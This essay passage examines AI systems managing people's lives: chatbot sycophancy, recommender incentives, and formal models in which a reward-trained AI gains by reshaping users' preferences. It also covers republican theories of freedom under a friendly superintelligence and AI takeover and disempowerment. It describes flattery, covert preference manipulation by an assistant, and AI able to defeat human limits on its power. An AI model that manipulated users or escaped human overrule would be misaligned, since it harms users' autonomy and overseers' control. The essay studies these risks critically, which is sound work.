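OpenAI's update is a small example of what could go wrong with a manager that relies on satisfaction scores. The ratings were probably sincere. People liked each answer when they saw it, and the problem became obvious only when they looked at the model's behaviour as a whole. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update changed what people want. Formal models can be used to study why training on such ratings might lead a system to do that.

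The episode also ended well because of conditions the town would lack. Many users remembered the previous version and could compare it with the new one. They could mock the new one in public or switch to a competitor, and people at the company had the authority to withdraw it. If the town's AI systems gradually became more flattering over twenty years and nobody could overrule them, residents might not remember the old version or be able to get it back.

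### Recommender systems

Recommender systems choose the videos, posts, songs and products that people see online. They affect far more people than chatbots with odd personalities do. Their defenders usually argue that they benefit users by estimating each person's preferences and satisfying them.

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that this justification fails because it treats preference satisfaction as the measure of welfare. They say research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related, and that it relies on old economic theories that psychologists and philosophers have since undermined. They doubt that the systems record genuine information about the preferences that matter to a person's welfare, and they call for researchers from several fields to work out a better foundation.

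A simplified formula for ranking social media posts, which Brown (2025) quotes in *Recommended Selves*, shows how the gap arises. It gives a post 1 point for the probability that the user will like it, 3 for the probability that she will comment and 10 for the probability that she will share it. It also adds points for the time she will spend looking at the post, and subtracts points for clickbait, poor-quality news and fake accounts.

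Suppose the system is choosing between two posts for Ruth. She would look at either for the same time, and neither would lose points.

| | Chance she likes it | Chance she comments | Chance she shares it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A furious argument about parking | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| A neighbour's new grandchild | 40% | 5% | 2% | 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.75 |

If a recommender system shows a user named Ruth an argument about parking and she joins in, the system will count that as a success, even though she might much prefer to be someone who ignored such arguments. Brown, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, calls a desire about one's own desires "second-order", and argues that recommender systems frustrate these desires because they learn from clicks and comments, which reveal little about them.

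Khosrowi and Beck's objection applies even if recommender systems never change anybody's preferences. If they do change preferences, Elster's objection to utilitarianism applies as well. Neither objection shows that recommender systems make people worse off, since a system with no good theory behind it may still recommend a song that someone loves.

### Workers whose boss is an app

Ride-hailing drivers come closer than chatbot users to living under AI management. Software offers them trips, sets their fares and tracks their ratings, and they can't overrule it when they think it has made a mistake. Lindsey Cameron studied drivers over seven years for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024). To her surprise, many of them liked the work and felt they had choices in it.

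Cameron traces drivers' sense of choice to the way the app divides up the work. Drivers make many small decisions, such as whether to take the next trip, within limits the company sets. Some followed the app's suggestions, while others tried to manipulate it. Both groups came to see themselves as skilful people making their own decisions, and both put in the effort the company wanted. Cameron thinks this sense of choice can hide what is wrong with the job.

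Alex Wood and colleagues studied online freelancers in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa in *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (2019). The platforms controlled these workers largely through customers' ratings, which determined who got more work. The freelancers reported a good deal of freedom and variety in how they did their jobs, but also low pay, isolation, long and irregular hours, and lack of sleep.

In both studies, people could feel in control of their working day without having any control over the rules. The town's systems might raise an 8 in a similar way. Offering Tomas a choice of five jobs every morning would give him more options and might make him feel much freer, but it would give him no more say over who gets the shops.

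The comparison is limited because drivers who hate the app can quit, so those who stay may be unusually contented. Many drivers also compare the app with a human boss they liked less, and the app doesn't control their lives outside work. The two studies show that taking orders from software doesn't always make people dissatisfied, but they can't show how people would feel if the same software also chose their doctor.

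### Whether people are right to defer

Many of these findings have a more cheerful explanation. People may give high ratings to conversations in which a chatbot decides for them because they want somebody to decide for them and are better off for it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their feedback data could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't regard deference as a problem in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and a driver whose satellite navigator has made her forget how to navigate by the stars has lost nothing that matters to her values. They also say that a person in an acute crisis needs safety first, and that insisting on her independence could do harm.

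Brown makes a similar case about recommendations. People sensibly choose jobs and partners partly on friends' advice, and a good adviser can tell them something about themselves they had not seen. For example, a mother might ask a son who wants to treat cancer how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Brown thinks that even an algorithm can help by prompting people to question who they are, provided that they can control it and find out why it recommends what it does.

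This seems right about much ordinary use. A man who writes clumsy letters may express his feelings better with a chatbot's help than without it, and a rater who sees only the transcript can't tell him from a man who no longer knows what he feels. Most of the conversations rated as having "potential" for distortion may have involved none. Critics of AI management who treat every act of deference as a sign of distortion would repeat the mistake of outsiders who don't believe disabled people who say they are content.

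But the defence does not fit flattery. Someone who defers accepts a judgement that could have differed from her own, whereas a chatbot that always takes her side makes her more confident in the judgement she already had. Suppose that half the people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel were in the right, and that it sides with 90 per cent of those who were. If it also sides with 51 per cent of those who were in the wrong, the rate that Cheng and colleagues found on the Reddit posts, its support should raise a person's confidence that she was in the right from 50 per cent to only 64 per cent. Support from a frank friend who sided with the same share of people in the right, but only 10 per cent of those in the wrong, should raise it to 90 per cent. Participants who called the flattering chatbot objective were treating its support more like the friend's.

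It makes sense for a person to defer to an adviser who is more reliable than she is, provided she has some way of noticing if that changes. Ruth's trust in the clinic may well meet this standard, because she can see whether her husband recovers. Advice about whether to leave a marriage or what to want from life is harder to check, and Claude's conversations most often had the potential for distortion on these subjects.

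People who defer to a chatbot can stop, and the users who wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition were free to do so the next time. A resident of the town who regrets trusting the AI systems about where to live can tell them so, but they will still decide where she lives. People's willingness to take advice from a system they can ignore is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a system they could not ignore, and even weaker evidence that they would be right to accept it.

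## Models of an AI that can change what people want

A system trained on users' approval may learn to flatter them, as GPT-4o seems to have done in April 2025. Similarly, a system trained to satisfy people could end up changing what they want, because people are easier to satisfy when they want things that take fewer resources to provide.

In a simple example, Nora values self-government at 10 and comfort at 4. An AI system can do one of three things, and its score is the value of what she gets minus a penalty for the option it chooses. It can share control with her, with a penalty of 5 because shared decisions are slow. It can supply comfort, with a penalty of 1. Or it can first change her so that she values comfort at 10 and self-government at 2, and then supply comfort, with a total penalty of 2.

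| What the system does | Score by her final preferences | Score by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Shares control | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Supplies comfort | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Changes her, then supplies comfort | 10 − 2 = 8 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

If Nora's final preferences determine the score, the system changes her because doing so scores higher, even if it bears her no ill will. It would keep choosing this option until changing her took a total of 5 points off the score. If sharing control took off only 1 point, sharing would score 9, and the system would leave Nora as she is. The incentive to change people is therefore strongest when what they want is hard to provide, as self-government is for a manager that could decide everything faster alone.

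If the system scores its options by Nora's original preferences, it gets no reward for manipulating her, but it also ignores what she learns later. Changing her is then the worst option, so the system shares control. Suppose that after three years of this, Nora finds, without prompting from anyone, that she hates running things. She now values self-government at 3 and comfort at 9, so by her present preferences sharing control is worth 3 − 5 = −2 and comfort is worth 9 − 1 = 8. The system still scores sharing control at 5 and comfort at 3, so it keeps sharing control.

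### One person with two sets of preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem a general form. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step, the world is in a state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a state *s′*, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores the step. The system tries to maximize its total score.

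Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, to the model. It covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same step can therefore get different scores under the old θ and the new one, and somebody has to decide which score to use.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now wants the system never to show him this material, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he would want the system always to show it to him, even if he were to stop believing. No strategy is best by both standards, and they call such a case "normatively ambiguous".

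The mathematics provides no reason to side with the original Bob, though most people will. Nora's numbers could equally describe a gambler who values the casino at 10 and evenings with his children at 4. A system that got him to value the evenings at 10 and the casino at 2 would look like a good therapist, especially if he had asked for help. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that a new story about the same model can make the influence seem welcome. To tell therapy from manipulation, we need information that the numbers don't include, such as what the person agreed to and how the system changed them.

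### How far ahead the system plans

Suppose now that Nora's figures are yearly, and that her preferences in each year determine that year's score. Sharing control scores 5 a year. Changing her preferences takes two years, during which the system scores nothing. After that, comfort scores 10 − 1 = 9 a year.

| Years the system plans for | Shares control | Changes her |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 18 |
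| 5 | 25 | 27 |
| 20 | 100 | 162 |

A system changes Nora's preferences if it plans five years ahead, but not if it plans only four. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two sets of preferences, in which the person cannot change back. If the system's long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average it could get without the change (9 against 5 for Nora), then every optimal strategy over a long enough period includes changing the person. A large initial loss in score only lengthens the period required.

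The theorem is about the best possible strategy, which a real system might never find. Shorter planning periods make that strategy harder to find, because a system can't practise a two-year campaign of persuasion if its training never runs longer than a month.

But short planning periods also cause problems, because some influence brings an immediate reward and does its damage later. Clickbait gets a click now but gradually teaches people to distrust the recommendations. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead can account for the later loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods. So a designer can't remove every incentive to influence people by changing the length of the planning period.

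### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI that can change what people want, and they find a fault in each. Changing whose preferences count may therefore not solve the problem.

| Objective | What counts | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each moment, the person's preferences at that moment | Changing her pays if her later preferences are easier to satisfy |
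| Final reward | Her preferences at the end, applied to everything | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system has a free hand |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start, applied to everything | Can lock her in, change her anyway, or leave her miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The preferences she would have had at each moment without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
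| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
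| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have | May permit only inaction |

Some of these resemble existing systems. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained over many steps come closest to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

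Surprisingly, a system that optimizes initial reward, judging outcomes by a person's original preferences, can still change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, the philosopher who imagined the pleasureless drug. Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. A system that follows his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because it doesn't count his new preferences. Asking people for their preferences again periodically may not help, since Bob, as a believer, will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

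ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", which describes a strategy that every version of the person the system could bring about would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the strategies that meet this condition, the system must choose one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that any other qualifying strategy that is better for one version of the person is worse for another.

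In Nora's case, the result depends on what would happen if the AI did nothing. Suppose she would then have neither self-government nor comfort, and both the original and the changed Nora would score this at 0. Sharing control scores 5 for the original Nora but 2 − 5 = −3 for the changed one, which is worse than doing nothing, so the rule excludes it. Supplying comfort scores 3 for the original Nora and 9 for the changed one, while changing her first scores 2 and 8, so the rule selects comfort. This leaves Nora's preferences alone but denies her what she most wants, because the changed Nora can veto shared control even though she would exist only if the AI created her.

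Suppose instead that Nora would govern herself as before without the AI, and that the original Nora scores this outcome at 10. Nothing the system can offer her scores more than 5, so it must do nothing. The same happens with Bob. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers might ask whether to build a system at all if it has no unambiguously good actions.

They conclude that a neat solution may not exist, even on the generous assumption that the system knows exactly what people want and how those wants will change. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

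### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on that influence. A system would pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, but only in ways that respect five "meta-preferences". It should not bring her immediate wants, goals, identity and values into too sharp a conflict with each other. She should be able to approve of what happened when it is over. Her preferences should stay close to what they would have become under some baseline. The system should not add to factual errors that affect what she wants. And when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

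The limit on influence is the easiest to apply to Nora. Suppose we measure influence as the sum of the changes in her two values. The full change moves her 14 points, since self-government falls by 8 and comfort rises by 6. A limit of 4 would forbid that, but the system could still raise comfort from 4 to 8 and leave self-government at 10. If the total deduction for this change were also 2, it would score 8 − 2 = 6 by her final preferences, which still beats the 5 for sharing control. The system gains nothing by changing her only if the limit is 3 or lower, and a limit that tight might also rule out the influence a good teacher has on a student.

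The baseline matters as much as the limit. Kanwal and Tran allow it to vary, so a tutoring system might be compared with a human tutor. They admit a baseline of no intervention is not good enough when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. It is hard to say what the baseline would be for Ruth's granddaughter, who has grown up with the systems.

The limit on inner conflict could backfire. Nora wants some comfort and values running her own life, and these sometimes conflict. Kanwal and Tran would generally have a system help her bring her everyday goals into line with her deeper commitments. But their formula measures only how much the two conflict, so a system could reduce the conflict by weakening her commitments.

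Kanwal and Tran took the idea of meta-preferences from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which uses the term for a person's preferences about what she should prefer, now or in future. Franklin and colleagues add that people also care how their preferences form. Ines might not mind having become a gardener, but mind very much that her assistant arranged it without telling her. This suggests letting each resident set her own limits on such influence, but the assistant could change those limits too. If it first persuaded Ines that sensible people let their assistants guide their tastes, it could then guide hers without going against her wishes.

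### Aiming at something other than preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against treating preferences as the target of alignment. They accept that it makes sense for a system to aim at what a person would want if she were better informed, as long as her preferences change only because she learns more. But when her values themselves change, or adapt to an oppressive environment, her new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so the system can't use that standard to choose between them.

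"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, and admits that some choices are hard instead of trying to optimise her life. It lets her values grow through exploration and reflection, but does not manipulate them. It also respects other people, and might refuse to help her hurt someone.

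This handles Ines's case better than any of the eight objectives. Her assistant behaved badly by the standards of its job, just as a solicitor would by steering a client towards whichever house sale was the least work for the solicitor. We can judge the assistant this way without first deciding whether the old Ines or the new one is the authority on her life.

The words "manipulate" and "grow" raise the same difficulty, since the parties still have to agree which changes are acceptable. In the town, their idea of a good assistant would also have come largely from their assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues might reply that they never meant their proposal for such a place. They want many AI systems with different standards, and they warn that a single system serving everybody's combined preferences would concentrate immense power.

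In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) changes the measure of success instead. She values a system by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with a credible alternative, taking into account who gains and who loses. Changing what Nora wants would not score well on this measure, because it gives her no new capability and makes her care less about one she lacks.

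Ruan also sets minimum standards, or "floors", and no benefit elsewhere can make up for breaching one. They include freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, exit, and the right to appeal to a human being. The town fails to meet the floor on appeal to a human being, however good its clinics are. Ines's assistant breaches the floor on manipulation. Measuring capability alone would not have identified this problem, because her capability to move to the coast never shrank.

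Ruan argues that the more an AI system influences what people want, the less their choices show about their welfare, and the more safeguards and independent evidence are needed. That seems right, but her theory is conceptual and deliberately contains no equations. She leaves the exact floors and weights to democratic, professional and community decisions, so here too the people being influenced would have to help decide how much influence was too much.

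### Approval that the system has shaped

Reflective endorsement seems to answer the objection to changing what people want. If Nora learns exactly what the system did to her, thinks it over calmly and is glad, it may seem disrespectful to keep objecting.

Kanwal and Tran build a version of this test into their limits and apply it using the person's final preferences. The changed Nora would pass easily. She has comfort, which she values at 10, and shared control now looks to her like a lot of trouble for something worth 2. A Nora whom the system had left alone, and who had spent the same years arguing in meetings, might well have more regrets, so thoroughly changing a person's preferences can look better on this test than an honest partnership.

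Her approval is good evidence only if she would probably have disapproved of a change that was bad for her. But she, like Clara, would judge the change by values that the same process may have changed. If the system has also influenced what she regards as a good reason, whom she trusts and which memories come to mind, she may approve whether the change was good or bad. Asking her again every month wouldn't solve this, because the same influences could affect every answer. Her approval may still be correct, but an outsider can't learn much from it.

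Parents, schools and friends also shape how people think about their desires, but they usually want different things and often contradict each other. A girl whose mother despises gardening can hear the case for it from her aunt. In the town, one manager could influence both a person's desire and most of their thinking about it.

### Getting a more independent judgement

Several partial remedies exist, but the AI systems could withdraw any of them once nobody can overrule the systems. The remedies would therefore be most useful if people set them up before then and kept the power to enforce them.

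People can record their judgements before the influence begins, but this brings back the problem of the original preferences, as another of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. Obeying the first instruction may protect her from a weak moment, or it may hold her to a plan she has sensibly abandoned. Using a record as evidence is less dangerous than treating it as an order. If Ines had written that she would be happy to take up new interests but wanted to know whenever her assistant was encouraging one, her note could show that the assistant had wronged her, but it would not oblige her to move to the coast.

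Comparison groups can show how much a system changes people. Suppose 2,000 residents want to move to the coast, and researchers randomly give half of them the usual assistant and half one that never discusses where to live. Two years later, 300 of the first group and 700 of the second still want to go. The usual assistant has apparently changed the minds of about 400 people, even if no individual can tell whether she is one of them. The second group would also supply the baseline that Kanwal and Tran need. Ruan recommends a similar comparison for companies that replace workers with AI, using people who abstain or who get the system later, and following everyone long enough to see delayed effects.

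Such a trial can't show whether the 400 were better off. It also becomes harder to run as the systems spread, because people without the usual assistant still have neighbours who use it, and after a generation there may be no unaffected people left to compare with.

A real exit would give people housing, money and medical care elsewhere that the AI systems don't control. If residents left for a year or two and most chose to come back, that would be much better evidence for the town than any number of 8s. Time away might also undo some of the influence. In the model of Bob, his original preferences return when the system stops influencing him, so a break would reveal what the system had changed. But a break wouldn't reveal a permanent change, and people who no longer want to leave won't take one, as with Ines, who could have gone at any time.

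An adviser whom the systems neither choose nor train might help Ines more. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues for many legitimate centres of oversight over AI instead of one. It also distinguishes guidance that a person has authorised, in pursuit of her own deeper goals, from goals that somebody else imposes on her. An outside adviser with access to the assistant's records could show Ines when she and the assistant stopped discussing the sea, and ask whether she had authorised that change.

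The adviser could be a person or another AI system, but a second system trained on the same approval ratings might just tell Ines that her garden is lovely. It could also favour its owner's interests, particularly if the owner sold flats by the sea. She would do better with several advisers who disagreed, and enough time away from all of them to make up her own mind.

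## Whether a contented person can be unfree

Suppose Ines takes her time away, hears out several advisers who disagree, and goes home to her beans as happy as before. Her contentment would then be about as trustworthy as contentment gets, but she would be back under a power that nobody in the town can overrule. Whether that makes her unfree depends on what freedom is, and there is a well-known argument that freedom can't just mean getting what one wants.

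### The prisoner who comes to like his cell

The simplest view is that people are free if nobody stops them from doing what they want. Thomas Hobbes held roughly this view in the seventeenth century. His opponent John Bramhall raised the case of a man deciding whether to play tennis, unaware that somebody has shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that the shut door does not impede the man until he wants to play. By this reasoning, the AI systems stopped restricting Tomas's freedom when he stopped wanting a bakery.

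Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), argued that this can't be right. With a prisoner as the example, the argument has five steps:

1. Suppose a person is free as long as nobody stops him from doing what he wants.
2. A prisoner who wants to leave his cell is unfree, because a guard has locked the door.
3. The prisoner then comes to want to stay in his cell. Nobody is stopping him from doing what he wants, so by step 1 he is now free.
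4. But the door is still locked, and it is absurd that he could free himself just by changing his mind about the cell.
5. So step 1 is false. His freedom depends on whether the door is open, even if he has no wish to go through it.

Berlin argued that if freedom meant being able to do what one wishes, "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes, and I am made free." On that definition, a tyrant who conditioned his subjects to lose their original wishes and embrace the life he had invented for them would have liberated them. Berlin accepted that they might feel free, but he thought their condition was the very opposite of political freedom.

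Philip Pettit's (2009) lecture on Berlin, *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, expresses Berlin's disagreement with Hobbes in terms of probabilities. Suppose that at first there is a 90 per cent chance that Tomas will choose baking, which the systems are certain to block, and a 10 per cent chance that he will choose warehouse work, which they will allow. On Hobbes's view, Tomas's freedom depends on the chance that the systems will block the option he chooses, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Once Tomas no longer wants to bake and is certain not to choose it, that chance falls to 0. On Berlin's view, his freedom depends on each option separately, however unlikely he is to choose it. The chance that the systems would block him if he chose baking is 1 both before and after he changes his mind.

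Some people would reject step 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, some theorists accept that a contented slave is free, and Stoics and Buddhist sages sought freedom by getting rid of their desires. Berlin called the doctrine that people can free themselves this way a sublime form of sour grapes, two decades before Elster gave "sour grapes" a technical meaning. Berlin granted that self-denial can bring serenity and strength, but he argued that a man who escapes an enemy by locking himself indoors is less free than if he had beaten the enemy, though he may be freer than if he had been captured.

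The simple view also implies something hard to believe about people who start to want more. If a teacher in the town got her pupils interested in governing themselves, they would then want something the systems do not allow. On the simple view, she would have made them less free, although they still have every option they had before the lesson.

### How much an unwanted door matters

Pettit quotes a later essay in which Berlin says that a person's freedom depends on how many doors are open to him, how open they are, and where they lead. Where they lead has to count, because every society closes many doors that nobody would miss. The town's systems forbid swimming in the reservoir, for example, but this restricts freedom far less than abolishing the vote would.

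But someone then has to decide how valuable each prospect is, and adaptation can affect that decision. Clara used to value self-rule at 10 and now values it at 2. If we use her present values, its absence counts only a fifth as much as before, though self-rule is still unavailable to her. To avoid this, we would have to use her earlier values or a standard that doesn't depend on hers, such as Nussbaum's list. The argument about the prisoner therefore shows that Clara can't become free merely by becoming content, but it doesn't establish how unfree she is.

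Ines's case is different because she could have gone to the coast at any time. Pettit's lecture offers one way to explain what happened to her, since he counts deceiving or manipulating a person as interference, as well as blocking her options. The philosopher John Christman offers another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person's freedom depends partly on how she forms her desires. A woman who follows her family's strict religious teaching is free in this sense if she knew of other reasonable ways to live and weighed them rationally. She is unfree if her family used indoctrination, manipulation or deceit to make her want to conform. On Christman's view, there is nothing wrong with Ines wanting to grow beans, but her assistant made her less free by the way it got her to want this.

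### The friendly doorkeeper

Berlin distinguished the question of who governs a person from the question of how far the government interferes with her. He was chiefly defending freedom from interference, and he accepted that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a good deal of it. Pettit thinks this is an unstable position, because an argument very like the one about the prisoner applies to the despot:

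1. Suppose a person is free as long as nobody would interfere with her, whichever option she chose.
2. A doorkeeper can lock any of her doors whenever he likes, and he dislikes her enough to do it, so she is unfree.
3. She flatters him until he grows fond of her and leaves every door open. By step 1, she is now free.
4. But he can still lock the doors whenever he likes, and it is absurd that she could free herself by fawning on him.
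5. So step 1 is false. She is free only if nobody has the doorkeeper's power.

Philosophers call this view of freedom "republican", after a tradition that began in ancient Rome. Its central idea is that a person is free only if no one dominates her, meaning that no one has the power to interfere with her at will, whether or not they use it. A slave is therefore unfree even if her master leaves her alone all day. Pettit adds that the doorkeeper may hold this power "willy nilly", without wanting it. His example is the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who depends on her husband's goodwill.

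Sparrow applies the argument to a superintelligent AI that is friendly to people. He uses a definition from Pettit's earlier work, by which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Laws in a working democracy are not arbitrary in this sense, so citizens can obey them and still be free.

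Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that this applies to a friendly AI even if, as a defender might say, it would interfere only when this was in people's interests. People remain free under a power only if they can effectively contest what it does. Power must be "hostage to reason", which means that a government has to justify its decisions to the citizens, and the citizens must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. The town's residents can object to a decision but can't stop it.

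Sparrow also considers an AI that would ask people what they wanted and do it, like a civil service. He thinks this would not solve the problem, because most people who write about superintelligence assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. It would obey people only as long as it wanted to. People would be like well-treated pets, which can roam the house only while their owner allows it.

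Ruth is in this position even though the systems have never refused her anything. The definition of domination doesn't include how she feels about her life, so her contentment isn't evidence that she is free of it.

### An AI that cannot want to harm people

Some researchers hope to guarantee that a friendly AI would never want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He says it "seems" that people would still be dominated by the AI, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He thinks people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

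A husband who could never bring himself to hit his wife may still be strong enough to hurt her. If that strength alone makes him her master, then people living under an AI would stay unfree whatever limits were put on what it can want. If such a limit would free them, then their freedom depends on whether the AI could ever come to want to harm them. Pettit's argument doesn't settle this, because it relies on what would happen if a doorkeeper turned hostile, and an AI with such a limit can't turn hostile.

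Sparrow also has practical doubts. He isn't sure that a machine with fixed limits on its desires would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. He doubts that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence. If they did, the machine might permanently hold a mistaken idea of what was good for them.

The doubt about whether the AI systems are agents matters because Berlin counted only obstacles created by other human beings as limits on political freedom, so people who can't jump more than ten feet in the air do not lack it. If the systems are not agents, perhaps Tomas's four refusals were just bad luck, like four wet summers for a farmer. But Berlin also said that a poor man can see himself as unfree if he believes he is poor because of arrangements that other people have made. People built the systems and let them allot the shops, so Tomas could make the same complaint even if the systems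 are not agents.

A guarantee against harmful wishes would also not cover much of what the systems do, such as turning Tomas down with the best intentions. An AI that could never want to harm anyone might still overrule people about what was good for them. On Pettit's definition, its power is arbitrary unless something forces it to respect their interests as they see them. Designers could meet that condition by making the AI unable to persist with a decision once the residents had voted against it. The residents would then be free of its domination, but they would no longer live under AI management.

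### Interference that will probably never come

Other philosophers think Pettit exaggerates the importance of power that nobody is likely to use. Goldwater explains that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer judge unfreedom by how likely interference is, which depends on the facts of each case. For Pettit, slaves are unfree by definition, however unlikely their masters are to interfere with them.

Suppose Ruth wants to keep her flat, and could live either in the town or in a nearby city with an elected council. Neither the AI systems nor the council would take her flat while they were friendly. If the council turned hostile, the courts would nearly always stop it from taking the flat.

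| | Chance of turning hostile this year | Chance of taking the flat if hostile | Overall chance that Ruth loses the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| City council | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Ruth is ten times less likely to lose her flat in the town, so the probabilists would say she is freer there in this respect. Pettit would reply that the overall chance is low only because the systems are friendly. He thinks Ruth is free only if the chance of interference would stay low even if the powerful party turned hostile. By that standard, she is much freer in the city.

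His main argument for this standard is that people could otherwise free themselves by flattery. The probabilists have a reasonable answer. They can agree that a woman who must flatter the doorkeeper is less free than she should be, because she has lost the option of keeping her doors open without flattering him. But this answer doesn't help anyone who wants to criticise the town, where residents can be as rude to the systems as they like. Unless residents lose some other option, the probabilists will see little unfreedom in Ruth's position, though they will still count the refusals that Tomas received.

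The probabilists need to know that the chance of interference is low, which is difficult when nobody can inspect or restrain the systems. If the systems had a 5 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, the town would still have a 36 per cent chance of twenty years without trouble. So the town's good record doesn't show that the yearly risk is anywhere near 0.1 per cent. Courts and elections give people some protection even when they have misjudged those in power, which is a good reason to want these institutions on either theory of freedom.

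Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, makes a more radical objection. To be free from domination by their government, the people must be powerful enough to resist it. But if they are, he argues, they are also powerful enough to dominate any individual among them. If the town's adults could overturn any decision by a vote, a majority of them could vote to give Ruth's flat to somebody else.

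A republican might answer that a majority is hard to assemble, and that neighbours who vote to evict Ruth know that a later majority could evict them. That seems right, but it makes domination a matter of degree. Ruth's brother could still say that the AI systems dominate her far more than her neighbours would, but not that a vote would free her from domination altogether.

### Three ways to lose power

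Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three losses that people may have in mind when they worry that AI will "disempower" humanity. He uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good, has power over them but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance by getting food and shelter and forming friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

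| | Does it happen in the town? | Does contentment count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Yes, if Sparrow is right | No |
| Incapacitation | Mostly not, and the clinics probably increase people's capacities | Somewhat, as people who couldn't build a decent life would often mind |
| Disenfranchisement | Not because of one town, but yes if AI systems ran every place this way | No |

Bales points out that illegitimate power *over* people always comes at their expense, whereas the power *to* do things need not. A researcher who cures cancer becomes more powerful, and so do the patients, who can now do more with their lives. So a town could have extremely capable AI systems, and residents who can do more than before, without anyone dominating anyone, as long as people can overrule the systems.

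Bales also distinguishes between being able to control people and actively controlling them. The systems have used their power against Tomas, and they could use it against Ruth but so far have not. Bales thinks that sufficiently powerful AI systems would plausibly dominate people in the sense of being able to control them, so he focuses on whether they would actively do so. His arguments on that question assume that the systems do not care about human flourishing, so they give little reason to expect that a well-meaning manager would incapacitate anyone.

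Ines's assistant is hard to classify. Bales mentions in a note that AI systems might influence the course of civilisation indirectly, by shaping people's preferences and beliefs. He says this is not disenfranchisement, though it raises similar issues. If every voter in the nearby city had an assistant like Ines's, the citizens would still make all the decisions, but the assistants might largely determine what they decided.

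### What the lost freedom is worth

Even if the residents are unfree, the town might still be worth having. Berlin thought that a person could be right to give up some freedom for justice or out of love for other people. He wrote that a gain in happiness or peace might compensate for lost liberty, "but the loss remains", and that calling the compensation another kind of freedom is a confusion. So the town's defenders can argue that its clinics leave residents better off even though the missing vote leaves them less free, but they should not claim that the clinics give residents a different sort of liberty.

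Berlin also said that freedom is not everyone's most urgent need, and that an Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine first. He added that the freedom the peasant may need later is the same freedom that professors and millionaires need. The first point would have been a strong argument for AI management if the town had been starving when the systems took over. It is weaker after twenty years in which nobody has gone short of food.

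Sparrow thinks the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed" to justify people becoming an AI's pets. He doesn't rule out that people should sometimes agree to it, but he says they should see it as a threat rather than a promise. Bales likewise suggests in a note that people can benefit from a power that dominates them, in which case the harm of domination must be weighed against the benefits.

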